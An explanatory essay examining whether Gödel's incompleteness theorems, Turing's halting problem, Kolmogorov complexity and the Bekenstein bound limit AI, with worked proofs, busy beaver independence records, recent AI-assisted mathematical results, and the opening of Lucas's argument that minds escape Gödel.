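# Do Gödel's theorems, Solomonoff induction and the Bekenstein bound limit what AI can do?

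## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Four results from logic, computing and physics limit what any procedure or physical object can do, and commentators now cite all four as limits on artificial intelligence. The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a machine can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some arithmetical truths cannot be proved from them. The mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that some precisely stated problems have no general step-by-step solution. In the 1960s the researcher Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method for predicting the next item in any stream of data, but no computer can carry it out. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that a region's size and energy limit how much information it can hold, and physicists call this maximum the Bekenstein bound.

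An editorial in The Indian Express in November 2026 is a fair example of the claim that Gödel's theorems limit AI. On 29 September, President Trump had ordered the US executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to reflect the technology's "limitless opportunities", as Goel reported in *Trump renames AI 'Super Intelligence', calls it 'much bigger than internet'*. The editorial writer asked what the limits might be and suggested Gödel's theorems. An obvious objection is that language models work by statistics, while Gödel's theorems are about formal logic. The writer replied in half a sentence that probability and statistics "are themselves formal systems", and much of the argument depends on that reply.

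### Three claims that people run together

Some people cite the theorems to argue that machines must stay below humans. Mind Matters' *Programmer* (2024) introduces an extract from a book chapter by the programmer Winston Ewert with the remark that no computer knows when another computer will halt, "though humans do". In Ewert's view, people can build only "halting detectors" weaker than the ones in their own heads. If so, the mind does something that no program can. But the argument works only if humans are right about every program, and programmers have experience only with the programs they happen to meet. Highfield (2026) is more careful in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*. He thinks Turing's result should make people "wary" of assuming that digital computation can reproduce anything a brain does. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) give a formal version in *Limitations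 on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. They prove, under their own definitions, that an accurate and trusted AI must fail at some tasks that a human can provably solve.

Others hold that the theorems bind humans as well as machines, and so give humans no advantage. This is the shared-limits reply. *90 Jahre her* (2021), a guest article in the FAZ for the ninetieth anniversary of Gödel's paper, credits Gödel with finding limits on every kind of AI that computes, and adds that people who took this as proof of human superiority misunderstood him. The reply is strongest if mechanism is true, that is, if a machine could produce human thought, or at least its output. Nobody has proved mechanism, and nobody has refuted it to general satisfaction. *Will AI Succeed?*, the draft of one side of a debate book, argues that only a mathematical proof could show that thinking is beyond computation,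 and that no such proof has won the acceptance that Turing's did. That removes a reason to doubt that AI can match people, but it doesn't give a reason to believe that it can.

Some limits apply to humans and AI alike. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, pairs Gödel's theorem with the mathematics of chaos, where small errors grow exponentially. If errors grow at rate λ and a forecaster's measurements are off by ε, the forecast stays within a tolerance δ for a time of about T = (1/λ) ln(δ/Cε), where C is a constant. Measuring ten times more accurately lengthens T by only 2.3/λ. Ganguly writes that such limits "persist regardless of scale", which is right for this formula because a bigger model doesn't make the measurements more accurate, but the formula applies equally to human meteorologists. Ganguly also proposes that no agent can work out its own forecasting horizon in every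 environment, but the argument is a sketch that appeals to Turing's result without building the translation that a proof would need.

Others accept that the limits apply to both but doubt that they matter. The essay *Incompleteness ex machina*, written 88 years after Gödel's paper, points out that nobody knew whether any major open problem in mathematics outside transfinite set theory was undecidable in Gödel's sense. Its examples included P versus NP and the Yang–Mills mass gap.

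Headlines can easily confuse the claim that AI cannot be all-powerful with the claim that it cannot surpass humans. InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an article in the magazine Futura, uses Turing's result to argue that no all-powerful digital mind can exist. Futura's own link presents the article as an explanation of "why AI will never surpass us". A machine could surpass every human at everything and still be far from all-powerful.

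### Machines, and what they can compute

A Turing machine is Turing's idealised computer. It has a finite program and an endless tape divided into squares. At each step it reads one square, and its program determines what symbol it writes, how it moves and what it does next. For example, a machine can have just two rules. If the square holds a 1, the machine leaves it and moves right. If the square is blank, it writes a 1 and halts. Started at the left end of 111, this machine finishes with 1111, so it adds one to any number written in tally marks. More elaborate machines differ from it only in having more rules.

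A problem is computable if a Turing machine could solve it with a step-by-step procedure that eventually finishes. For example, a machine can find out whether 91 is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 4 and so on, until it finds that 7 divides it evenly. A problem is still computable if the procedure would take longer than the age of the universe.

The Turing machine, introduced in 1936, can stand for computing in general because of the Church–Turing thesis. In the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" computation. An effective method consists of a finite number of exact instructions and requires no ingenuity, like long division as children learn it. Because this notion is informal, nobody can prove the thesis outright. The evidence for it is that very different attempts to define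 effective computation turned out to be equivalent. Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, Turing's machines and a model Emil Post published in 1936 all compute exactly the same things, as do ordinary programming languages given enough memory.

According to the same encyclopedia, writers on the philosophy of mind often misread the thesis, which is about what someone could do by following instructions, not about whether a program can copy whatever a brain or any other physical object does. Highfield's doubts are about that kind of copying. He describes work by Peter Coveney and colleagues on a very simple chaotic rule that multiplies a number between zero and one by a constant, keeps only the fractional part, and repeats. With 2 as the constant, each step discards the first binary digit. A computer that stores a couple of dozen digits therefore reaches zero after a couple of dozen steps and stays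 there, while the true sequence keeps varying, and storing more digits only delays this.

That problem comes from using a fixed number of digits. A Turing machine can use as many digits as the run requires, so long as some program can generate the digits of the starting value. The Church–Turing thesis doesn't settle whether brains depend on quantities that no program can generate, which is a question about physics.

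### Formal systems

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. For example, a system could have one axiom, "0 is even", and one rule, which allows a step from "n is even" to "n + 2 is even". Applying the rule three times proves "6 is even", and anyone can check the proof without knowing what "even" means. This system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements.

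Now add "1 is even" as an axiom. The system proves that 7 is even, so it has stopped being sound. Yet it is still consistent, which means that it never proves a contradiction; it has no way to state that 7 is *not* even, so it can never contradict itself. Soundness guarantees consistency, and the reverse fails. Arguments about Gödel and AI go wrong surprisingly often by sliding from one word to the other. (The number of axioms does not matter much, incidentally. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, speaks of a finite set of rules or axioms, but Gödel's theorem also covers infinitely many axioms if a program can list them.)

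Checking proofs by machine is now routine. The Indian Express editorial also reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped a Helsinki team read Gödel's unpublished notebooks. UA.News' *AI helped uncover hundreds of unknown theorems in Gödel’s notes* reports that Claude picked out 663 theorems for which Gödel had a proof, a sketch or at least an idea. The team ran them through Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. About 400 were correct as worded, about 200 needed a clearer statement or extra assumptions, and about 50 were false.

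Probability theory does have axioms, and a logician can write it out as a formal system. But a language model is a program that does a great deal of arithmetic to pick the next word, not a proof in that system. Its output isn't limited to theorems, and it can assert a falsehood or contradict itself. Turing's result applies to it because it is a program. To apply Gödel's theorems, one has to say which formal system is supposed to correspond to what the model asserts.

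### The halting problem

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. No program can do this for all cases. The full proof below follows the version in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024).

1. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect detector. Given any program and any input, it always answers, and always correctly, "halts" or "runs for ever".
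2. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as input to a program, including itself. Use the detector to build a new program, q. Given a program p, q runs the detector on the question of whether p halts when its input is p.
3. If the detector's answer is "halts", q goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", q stops at once.
4. Now run q with q as its input. If q halts, the detector must have answered that it runs for ever. If q runs for ever, the detector must have answered that it halts. Either way the detector was wrong about q.

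So no perfect detector exists. The argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, because step 2 holds for any program, whether it is a list of rules or a neural network with trillions of parameters.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because it uses the diagonal of a table that lists the programs down the side and the same programs, as inputs, along the top.

| Program | input A | input B | input C | input D |
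|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **halts** | runs on | halts | halts |
| B | runs on | **runs on** | halts | runs on |
| C | halts | halts | **halts** | runs on |
| D | runs on | halts | runs on | **runs on** |
| q | runs on | halts | runs on | halts |

The row for q is the diagonal with every entry reversed, so it differs from row A in the first column, from row B in the second, and so on, however long the table is. If the table lists every program, q cannot be in it. But if a perfect detector existed, q would be a program and would have to be in the table.

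The trick goes back to Georg Cantor, who used it in 1891 to show that infinities come in different sizes. It works in much the same way each time. Given a proposed universal method, one builds a case that does the opposite of what the method implies about it. Gödel's proof uses a sentence that amounts to "this system does not prove this sentence". The philosopher Hilary Putnam later used the trick against universal rules of learning, and the AI researcher Shane Legg against universal predictors.

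Turing never stated the halting problem. Hamkins and Nenu found that the word "halt" does not occur in his 1936 paper, whose machines are designed to run forever. He asked whether a machine would keep printing digits without end, which is strictly harder to decide. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because he created the whole framework.

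### Every case and this case

The theorem is that no single method settles every case, which is different from saying that there are cases nobody can settle. Any one program with one input either halts or runs for ever. A trivial program that always prints "halts" is correct in the first situation, and one that always prints "runs for ever" is correct in the second. No single case is therefore uncomputable, though nobody may know which of the two programs is right.

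Individual cases can be hard. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that searches for twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13, and prints one more digit each time it finds a new pair. It keeps printing forever exactly when there are infinitely many twin primes, which was an open question when they wrote. Krötzsch (2026), in the lecture course *Theoretische Informatik und Logik*, notes that there are specific Python programs whose halting the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove, if those axioms are consistent. A stronger set of axioms may settle the matter, but according to *Incompleteness ex machina*, anyone who wanted to settle everything would have to keep adding new axioms without end.

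Turing's theorem is a worst-case limit. It shows that every method fails on some case, but not how often. Some cases are easy, such as a loop counting from one to ten, which clearly stops. Simply running a program and waiting eventually identifies every program that halts, but never gives an answer about the others. If a detector is allowed to answer "don't know", step 4 of the proof fails, because the detector can give that answer about q without contradiction. Such a detector can be right every time it gives a definite answer, and its makers can keep improving it indefinitely, but there will always be programs about which it answers "don't know".

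### Bits and shortest programs

Solomonoff's and Bekenstein's results rely on a measure of information. The unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Six bits identify one square on a chessboard, because halving 64 squares six times leaves one.

The complexity of an object can also be measured in bits. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits of alternating 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because the program "print 01 half a million times" produces them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that produces it is much shorter than the record itself. This is because there are fewer short programs than long strings. Among strings of any given length, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Changing the programming language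 changes these figures by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator from one language to the other.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, the length of the shortest program that prints it, is not computable. Suppose a program of 100,000 bits could calculate it. With a few more lines, the program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The enlarged program would be only a little over 100,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print. If the calculating program were longer, a higher threshold would give the same contradiction, since writing a bigger number takes very few extra digits.

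This too is a limit on getting every case exactly right. Any file-compression program gives an upper estimate of the length of the shortest program that prints a string, and a better compressor gives a closer estimate. But a shorter program may still be running, and we would have to solve the halting problem to be sure that it will never print the string. The Solomonoff predictor, which considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight, has the same problem.

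### What to ask of a theorem

Anyone who claims that a theorem limits AI should explain what the theorem assumes, what it rules out, and whether a useful AI would need to do what it rules out.

Turing's halting theorem assumes machines with unlimited memory, which no actual computer has. It rules out a detector that can always correctly tell whether any given program will halt. Whether anyone needs such a detector depends on the job. A programmer looking for endless loops in a banking system can use a tool that sometimes answers "don't know", and can rewrite the code until the tool confirms there are none. But no inspector can guarantee a correct verdict on every program anyone submits, whether the inspector is a machine or, if the shared-limits reply is right, a person.

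## What Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out

Gödel's 1931 paper contains two incompleteness theorems about formal systems. The first, in its modern form, applies to any consistent system whose axioms a program can list and that is strong enough for a modest amount of arithmetic with whole numbers. There is always some statement about whole numbers that such a system can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel's original proof assumed slightly more than consistency, and the logician J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936. The second theorem is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, provided it has enough arithmetic to reason by induction.

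If any one of the conditions fails, a system can be complete, meaning that it proves or disproves every statement in its language. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is complete, and so is Alfred Tarski's version of Euclidean geometry. A system that takes every true statement about whole numbers as an axiom is consistent and complete, but no program can list its axioms, so nobody could check a proof in it. An inconsistent system is also complete, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

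### From the halting problem to the first theorem

Gödel's own proof turns statements into numbers so that a sentence about numbers can also be about itself. The halting problem gives a shorter proof.

The system, which we call F, has enough arithmetic to prove that a program halts whenever it does, because a complete record of the run is a finite calculation that F can check. We assume for now that F is also sound.

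1. Suppose F could settle every case, so that for each program and input it proves either "this halts" or "this runs for ever".
2. Write a program that goes through all possible texts in order of length and picks out the ones that are valid proofs in F.
3. To find out whether some program halts, run this search until it turns up a proof one way or the other. By step 1 it always will, and because F is sound the answer is correct.
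4. That makes the search a perfect halting detector, which cannot exist. So F leaves at least one case unsettled.

If F cannot settle whether a program halts, the program must run forever, because if it halted, F could prove that from the record of the run. The statement "This program runs forever" is therefore true, but F cannot prove it.

The argument doesn't identify the program, and it assumes soundness where Gödel's theorem needs only consistency. A diagonal argument fixes both problems. Let g be a program that takes a program p, searches F's proofs for one showing that p runs for ever when its input is p, and stops if it finds one. If g stopped when run on itself, F would have proved that it runs for ever, but the record of the run would let F prove that it stops, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, g runs for ever on itself and F cannot prove that it does. *Advanced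 topics on Busy Beavers*, from bbchallenge, an online project that studies small Turing machines, gives a similar proof but relies on soundness at a step where consistency would be enough.

A consistent F might still prove the false statement that g stops. Rosser's idea avoids this problem by using a different program, r, that searches F's proofs for statements about r itself. If it finds a proof that r prints 0, it prints 1 and stops. If it finds a proof that r doesn't print 0, it prints 0 and stops. In either case, F could also prove the opposite by following r's run, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore can neither prove nor disprove that r prints 0.

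### Why the system cannot prove its own consistency

The argument about g showed that if F is consistent, then g runs for ever on itself. Proofs in F are finite strings of symbols, and whole numbers can encode these strings, so F can express the argument as arithmetic. With induction, F can also carry it out. Showing this in detail takes up most of a full proof of the second theorem.

So F proves "if F is consistent, g runs for ever on itself". If F also proved "F is consistent", it would prove that g runs for ever on itself. But a consistent F never proves that.

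A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including that it is consistent. The second theorem matters more because it undermined the mathematician David Hilbert's hope of justifying the strong axioms of modern mathematics using only weak and uncontroversial ones. A strong system can normally reproduce any proof available in a weaker one that it contains. If the weaker system could prove the stronger one consistent, the stronger one could prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out.

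### Chaitin's version

In the early 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin found a form of incompleteness based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string. For every system F that meets Gödel's conditions, there is a number L such that F cannot prove that any specific string has complexity greater than L.

Suppose a 20,000-bit program can check proofs in F, and L is 30,000. A slightly longer program could search F's proofs until it finds one showing that some particular string has complexity above 30,000, then print that string. If the search succeeded, a program of little more than 20,000 bits would have printed a string that F proves needs more than 30,000. F could also prove that the program prints this string, which would be a contradiction. So if F is consistent, the search never succeeds.

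Strings of this kind are easy to produce. If you toss a coin 30,021 times and write down the results, the chance that the string has complexity above 30,000 is better than 99.9999%. F can prove that the great majority of strings of this length are that complex, but it can't prove it of any particular one.

A system can prove statements more complex than its own axioms, though people sometimes say Chaitin's theorem rules this out. For example, F easily proves that a string with a billion bits of complexity equals itself. L also doesn't measure how strong a system is. Adding a thousand redundant axioms lengthens the search program, which raises the L that this proof gives, but doesn't let F prove anything new.

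The theorem implies that an AI compressing data or looking for the simplest explanation of them can never prove within F that it has found the shortest program, unless that program has fewer than about L bits.

### What follows for a program that proves theorems

A program that only prints proofs in a fixed system F that meets the conditions will never print a proof that F is consistent, or that g runs for ever on itself, however fast its hardware or clever its search. If someone asks it to settle a statement and it hasn't answered after a year, F may be unable to settle the statement, or the search may need more time, and no general method can tell which.

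The first theorem also applies to programs that have no formal system inside them. If a neural network runs without outside input and prints statements about whole numbers, we can treat everything it ever prints as an axiom, and a program can list these axioms by running the network. If they are consistent and include basic arithmetic, the theorem applies to them. So no program of any design can print every truth about whole numbers and no falsehoods. This is a better reason to apply Gödel to language models than the Indian Express editorial's reply that statistics is itself a formal system.

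But the theorem applies only if the network's statements are consistent with one another. Language models make mistakes, and after a single contradiction the theorem no longer applies. An unreliable program is still limited, but to judge its limits one has to look at how often it is wrong.

A program that can revise its answers can eventually answer every halting question correctly, which no program limited to a single, final answer can do. Asked whether a program p halts, it immediately replies "runs for ever". Then it runs p, and if p halts, it changes its answer to "halts". It changes its answer at most once and ends up right for every p, including the cases that F can't settle. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold both analysed trial-and-error procedures of this kind in 1965. An observer can't always tell whether "runs for ever" is the final answer, so the procedure doesn't contradict Turing's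 theorem, which concerns methods that finish and give a reliable answer.

A mathematician who makes a conjecture, finds an error and revises works more like this than like a machine that prints theorems. So does an AI agent that runs experiments. Neither is guaranteed to be right at any given moment, but that is a much weaker restriction than being unable to reach the right answer.

### Adding the missing sentence

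Suppose F is sound, and let G be the sentence "g runs for ever on itself". G is true, but F can't prove it. Let F′ be F with G added as an axiom. F′ proves G in one line, and it is still sound because G is true.

F′ also meets Gödel's conditions, so a new program, g′, can search the proofs of F′ as g searched those of F. F′ cannot prove that g′ runs for ever on itself. Adding that sentence to F′ as an axiom gives a system F″, which has an unprovable sentence of its own, and so on without end.

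The standard axioms of mathematics, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), can't prove their own consistency if they are consistent. *FFL Monthly Report 2025/10* (SnO2WMaN, 2025) announced that the Formalized Formal Logic project had proved ZFC's consistency in Lean, a proof-checking program whose underlying logic is stronger than ZFC. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorems, because the proof was in Lean's logic, not in ZFC. It won't reassure anyone who doubts ZFC, because they have more reason to doubt Lean's stronger assumptions. Lean's logic, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency either.

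An AI that adds axioms automatically can get past the limits of the system it started with. But if it adds them by a fixed rule and with no outside input, a program can list everything it will ever prove, and Gödel's theorem applies to that whole collection if it is consistent. This argument doesn't apply to an AI that takes suggestions from people or adopts an axiom because experiments support it, since its program alone no longer determines what it will accept.

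Choosing good axioms is the harder part. Since F can't prove G, adding the negation of G instead would also produce a consistent system, but it would contain the false axiom that g stops. Consistency therefore doesn't guarantee that axioms are true, and whoever adds them needs some other reason to believe them. Mathematicians look at whether an axiom is plausible and whether its consequences fit with what they already accept. Gödel's theorems don't prevent an AI from doing the same.

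The theorems also don't show that any problem is out of reach in every system. A statement that is unprovable in one system can be proved in another, if only by adding it as an axiom. Showing that a particular famous problem can't be settled in ZFC requires a separate proof about that problem, which mathematicians have found in a few cases.

### Where incompleteness touches ordinary mathematics

Bischoff (2026), in *How the mathematician Gödel proved that not everything can be proven*, calls the continuum hypothesis probably the most famous statement that ZFC cannot settle. There are infinitely many whole numbers, and Cantor showed that the decimals form a larger infinity. The hypothesis is that no infinity lies between the two. Gödel showed around 1940 that ZFC can't disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC can't prove it, both assuming that ZFC is consistent.

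The continuum hypothesis is a slightly misleading example of Gödel's theorem, however. Gödel and Cohen proved that it is independent of ZFC by constructing different universes of sets, without using the incompleteness theorems. The first theorem concerns statements about whole numbers, which most mathematicians regard as true or false whatever the axioms, whereas mathematicians disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis is true or false at all. An AI that failed to prove it from ZFC would have missed nothing, because no such proof exists.

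Goodstein's theorem is closer to what Gödel had in mind. It concerns sequences like the one that starts with 4, written as 2². Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1, or 26. Writing 26 using powers of 3, changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41. The next numbers are 60, 83 and 109, but Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every sequence made this way eventually falls to zero, whatever number it starts from. For the sequence that starts at 4, the number of steps this takes has more than 121 million digits.

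Goodstein's proof used infinite numbers, which ZFC can handle. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for whole numbers alone, cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, even though the theorem is about whole numbers. Given enough time, one can work out any individual sequence in Peano arithmetic, but one cannot prove the general claim.

Paris and Leo Harrington had found an earlier example in 1977 by strengthening Ramsey's theorem. A simple case of that theorem is that among any six people, there are three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. The full theorem covers larger groups, more than two kinds of relationship, and relationships among more than two people at a time. Paris and Harrington numbered the people and added the requirement that the chosen group have at least as many members as the lowest number in it. In its general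 form, this version is also true, and ZFC also proves it, but Peano arithmetic cannot.

Both examples are natural mathematical statements that a weak system can't prove but the standard one can. Mathematicians normally work in something like ZFC, so neither has slowed them down.

### The busy beaver and the smallest unprovable machine

The busy beaver function shows that incompleteness affects even very small programs. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó proposed a game for Turing machines that start on a blank tape and use only the symbols 0 and 1. A machine's size is its number of states, and each state has one instruction for when the machine reads a 0 and another for when it reads a 1. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually halts.

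The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. To find them, according to Quanta Magazine (2025), researchers list every machine of the given size, simulate each one, discard those that show clear signs of never halting, and time the others. There are 6,561 machines with two states and about 16.7 trillion with five. The fifth value, BB(5), is 47,176,870, and Scientific American's *Mathematicians Have Finally Found the Fifth ‘Busiest Beaver’* reported that it had taken more than 40 years to find. The proof was written in Rocq, the program formerly named Coq. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), reports that Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July 2026 to translate the proof into Lean, except for the parts about two machines, which contributors added by the end of that month.

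No program can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, it would solve the halting problem for these machines, because an n-state machine still running after BB(n) steps will never halt. Finding BB(6) is already very hard. The newsletter counted 1,064 six-state machines that nobody had yet settled. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a lower bound for BB(6) that is a tower of powers ten million tens high.

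If set theory, the standard foundation for mathematics, is consistent, it can't prove the value of BB(n) once n is large enough. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state Turing machine can take before halting, when started on a blank tape. A Turing machine can go through every proof in set theory and halt if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If set theory is consistent, this machine runs for ever, but set theory can't prove that it does, because that would prove its own consistency. Let n be the number of states in this machine. If set theory could prove the value of BB(n), it could also prove that the machine was still running after that many steps, and therefore that it never halts. So set theory can't prove the value of BB(n) for this n or any larger one.

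The smaller the machine, the sooner incompleteness sets in. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the records, and these are some of them:

| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
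| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

Assuming set theory is sound, it therefore can't prove the value of BB(215). It can prove the value of BB(5), so the smallest n for which it can't do this is between 6 and 215 inclusive. The figure of 215 is the same with or without the axiom of choice. The wiki lists a 493-state machine for a system with a much stronger axiom about infinite sets added, so strengthening the axioms doesn't remove the limit.

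AI tools helped bring the figure down. Contributors used Claude to write formal, computer-checked proofs for the last three records in the table. The limits of a formal system don't stop an AI from doing ordinary mathematics about those limits, such as helping to find a smaller unprovable machine.

The true threshold may be far below 215. According to the wiki, Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that set theory stops being able to determine Busy Beaver values by 20 states at the latest, and in his post on BB(6) he wondered whether this might happen at about seven. Nobody has shown that. A seven-state machine has only 14 instructions, so a proof would make it harder to dismiss incompleteness as something that affects only strange, specially built sentences.

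In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson also shows how this applies to ordinary open problems. Yedidia had built a machine with 4,888 states that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. Another, with 5,372 states, halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. In 2016 nobody knew whether either machine would halt, and it was possible that ZFC couldn't settle the question. That changed for the Riemann machine in November 2026.

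### The mathematics that AI did in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and many mathematicians regarded it as the most important open problem in their subject. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof that he had found with Claude. He wrote that they had formalised the argument "without assumptions", meaning that it uses no unproved conjectures or added axioms (thezvi, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The formal version is 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean and the team behind Mathlib, its main library of proofs, expressed "full confidence" in it (Singal, 2026, *The Strange, Dark Tale*). Yedidia's 5,372-state machine, which halts only if the hypothesis is false, therefore runs for ever.

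The proof came at the end of an unusually productive few months for mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the six months before December. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the most in any earlier year was four.

It matters how many of these results are counterexamples, because incompleteness affects proofs and counterexamples differently. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number greater than 2 isn't the sum of two primes. Checking the even numbers in order will eventually find it, and Peano arithmetic can confirm that it is a counterexample. Incompleteness can therefore leave a conjecture of this kind unsettled only if the conjecture is true. A proof that Peano arithmetic can't settle Goldbach's conjecture would thus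 also prove the conjecture. So if AI were good only at finding counterexamples of this kind, one might say that its successes all lay outside the area where Gödel's theorem could be an obstacle.

djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results in the previous decade. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found a similar proportion in OpenAI's release of 6 October, with 78 counterexamples among 372 problems (21%).

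Two of the best-known results from late in the year were disproofs, though neither counterexample could be found by checking numbers in turn. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that any two corners of a high-dimensional shape with flat sides are joined by a path of edges whose length is at most some fixed power of the shape's dimension and number of sides. OpenAI's disproof was one of nine papers it released on 24 November, according to therandomarchivist in *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*. Sophie Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* that the proof passed a check in Lean.

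The other concerns the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that transforms the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller, nontrivial closed subspace into itself. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, with Claude as its author, that builds an operator with no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras blog, 2026) reports that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

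None of this contradicts Gödel's theorems. Any statement with a proof that Lean accepts is provable in Lean's formal system, while Gödel's theorem concerns statements that have no proof in the system. An AI could therefore solve every problem that has a solution in Lean without contradicting the theorem.

The theorems also never gave a reason to expect AI to fail on these problems. That would have required showing that the Riemann hypothesis, for example, can't be proved or disproved from the usual axioms, and nobody had done so. Anyone who argued in 2020 that incompleteness would keep AI from solving these problems was assuming that the usual axioms can't settle them, which doesn't follow from the theorems.

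Lean's logic is stronger than ZFC, so a theorem proved in Lean might in principle have no proof in ZFC. BusyBeaverWiki makes the same point about Rocq and the proof of BB(5), but adds that everything in that proof could be reproduced in set theory. The difference is unlikely to matter for most results.

A more practical difficulty is that Lean checks the proof but not whether the formal statement matches the original question. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a site, Left to Solve, where AI agents had produced valid proofs of wrongly stated problems. Someone still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it expresses what mathematicians meant, which is easier when the statement is short. Leech and colleagues note that one of OpenAI's results about the Riemann zeta function, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, had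 a nine-line formal statement, although the paper ran to 199 pages.

Checking a proof doesn't require understanding it, either. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the day after OpenAI's release that nearly all the proofs, including one of the Unique Games Conjecture, had apparently not yet been understood by any human. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is Aaronson's wife and had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. This is a problem for mathematicians, but it is unrelated to incompleteness, because the Lean certificate is valid whether or not anyone understands the proof.

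OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the AI, and more than 3,600 of them produced no result in the release. The company hadn't published which ones they were, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Some of them may be unprovable in Lean. But each published solution took an average of only about three hours of computing on ordinary public models, so it's much more likely that most of the unsolved problems were just hard. A list of them couldn't show which were unprovable and which were hard.

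One item in the October release is a theorem about what no algorithm can do. The equation y² = x³ − 2 has the whole-number solution x = 3, y = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of this general type, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Because of the 1970 result, Gödel's theorem applies to statements about such equations. BusyBeaverWiki describes an equation that Merlin Carl and Boris Moroz constructed in 2012, which has a solution only if a close relative of ZFC is inconsistent. If that system is consistent, the equation has no solution, but the system can't prove that it has none.

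OpenAI's model proved that no algorithm can decide this for fractions either, which had been an open question. The proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release. The result also applies to the model itself, which therefore can't give a correct yes or no for every such equation. The model can still solve many of them, as number theorists do, and each new method can add more.

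## The argument that human mathematicians escape Gödel's theorem

A consistent system F can't prove that the program g runs for ever on itself, although g does. Anyone who trusts F and follows the proof has learned something that F can't prove. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that people can outdo any machine in this way, and concluded that minds are not machines. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and rebuilt it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). If they are right, no program can reproduce everything that human mathematicians can do.

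### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, reasons roughly as follows.

1. A machine has a finite number of kinds of operation and a finite number of built-in assumptions. We could write these down as rules and axioms, so whatever the machine can produce as true corresponds to the theorems of some formal system.
2. Suppose that the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic. Gödel's method then gives a sentence that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system".
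3. The machine cannot produce that sentence as true.
4. A rational being who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. So a mind can do something that this machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.
6. The same steps work against any other machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

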